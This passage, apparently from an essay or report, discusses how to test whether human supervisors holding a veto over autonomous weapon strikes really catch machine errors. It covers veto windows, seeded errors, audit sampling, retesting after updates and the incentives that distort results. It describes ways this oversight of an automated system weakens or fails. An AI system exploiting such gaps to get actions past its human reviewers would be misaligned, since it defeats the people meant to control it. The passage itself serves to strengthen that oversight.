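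The earlier illustrative calculation suggests what the results might look like for supervisors who recognise 90 per cent of wrong actions when they have enough time.

| Veto window | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 90% |
| 45 seconds | 89% |
| 30 seconds | 81% |
| 20 seconds | 51% |
| 15 seconds | 19% |
| 12 seconds | 4% |

The catch rate levels off at 90 per cent, so these supervisors would probably fail a 59-error test however long the veto window was. More time can't help them find evidence that isn't on the screen or make them doubt a machine they trust. When the window is shorter than 30 seconds, lack of time is the main problem.

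A test of moderate size will detect the steep part of this curve but not the start of the decline. Testers need about 35 seeded errors at each of the two windows for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop from 81 to 51 per cent, and about 300 at each for the same chance of detecting the drop from 89 to 81 per cent. A designer who can run only the smaller test should choose a window well above the point where the catch rate visibly falls.

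Testers should then repeat the series at peak load. They should also watch for a rise in needless vetoes as the window shrinks. If supervisors start cancelling whatever they can't finish checking, the catch rate will not fall even though their judgement is getting worse.

### What a test can miss

A supervisor who knows that this morning's test will include wrong strikes will look for them. Mixing unannounced errors into ordinary work at a low rate reduces this effect. Airport security services already do this in baggage screening, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. Supervisors will still know that tests happen, but if the tests continue throughout service, some of the extra alertness may too.

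Testing needs more care with weapons than with luggage, because a missed seeded error must not cause a real strike. The test is safest in a simulator or on a real console with the weapon disconnected. If testers put seeded errors among live actions, the false announcement should go only to the screen, with no matching order to the weapon. Even then, a supervisor might take a real mistake for another harmless test and let it pass, so training has to teach supervisors to cancel any error they see, even if they think it is a test.

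Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, since testers can insert only mistakes they have thought of and usually leave evidence for the supervisor to find. Suppose supervisors catch every easy error and 60 per cent of hard ones. If 80 per cent of the errors in a test are easy, supervisors catch 92 per cent of them. If 80 per cent of the real errors are hard, the catch rate in service is 68 per cent.

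Testers can narrow this gap by recreating errors from accidents and close calls, and by asking a separate team to invent mistakes that the designers didn't foresee. Some tests should leave out the evidence that would reveal the error, to recreate the situation of the Patriot crew that saw nothing to make them doubt the symbol. Nobody could fairly blame a supervisor for missing such an error, but if every supervisor misses it, the veto gives no protection against that kind of mistake and the organisation needs another safeguard.

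Reviewers can also audit a random sample of real actions that went ahead, studying them later with more time and better evidence. If they check 299 and find none that were wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such actions were wrong. They can also use the audit to estimate the share of real errors that supervisors catch. If supervisors made 8 justified vetoes over a period and reviewers estimate from the audit that 2 wrong actions got through, supervisors caught about 80 per cent of the errors. If they caught a much higher share of seeded errors, the seeded errors were too easy. The estimate is rough with so few real errors, and it depends on reviewers being able to find out what the target really was.

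### Testing after the system enters service

A veto that passes its first test can fail a year later. Supervisors get used to a machine that is nearly always right, experienced people leave, and commanders add more drones. A software update may also remove the errors supervisors know how to spot and introduce ones they have never seen.

Regular seeded errors can reveal a decline in a supervisor's catch rate. Suppose each supervisor gets one seeded error per shift, and the organisation investigates if they miss three or more in a block of 20. If the supervisor's true catch rate is still 95 per cent, a block will trigger a needless investigation about 8 per cent of the time. If it has fallen to 80 per cent, a block will trigger an investigation about 79 per cent of the time. Twenty shifts is a long time to leave a weak veto in place, so a system that controls weapons needs more frequent tests,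 probably in short simulator sessions.

Changes to the system should prompt a full retest. The ICRC holds that a weapon needs a new legal review if machine learning alters how it selects or attacks targets, and the same change could invalidate an earlier veto test. A shorter veto window, a new display, a higher limit on drones per supervisor, or a move to a more crowded area could also invalidate it.

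If managers punish supervisors for their test results, supervisors will change how they use the veto. Punishing every missed seeded error will lead them to cancel anything that looks odd, which increases needless vetoes, while punishing needless vetoes will make them hold back from vetoing. The results are most useful for finding out which part of the arrangement failed. Someone outside the unit should run the tests, because a commander who needs the system tomorrow has a reason to choose errors that are easy to catch.

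The organisation should also decide beforehand what to do if supervisors fail the test. It could lengthen the window, reduce the number of drones or require approval until they pass again. If the system has to act too fast for any of these measures, its owners can keep the cancel button, but they should stop describing it as human control over each action and should set tighter limits on what the machine may attack.
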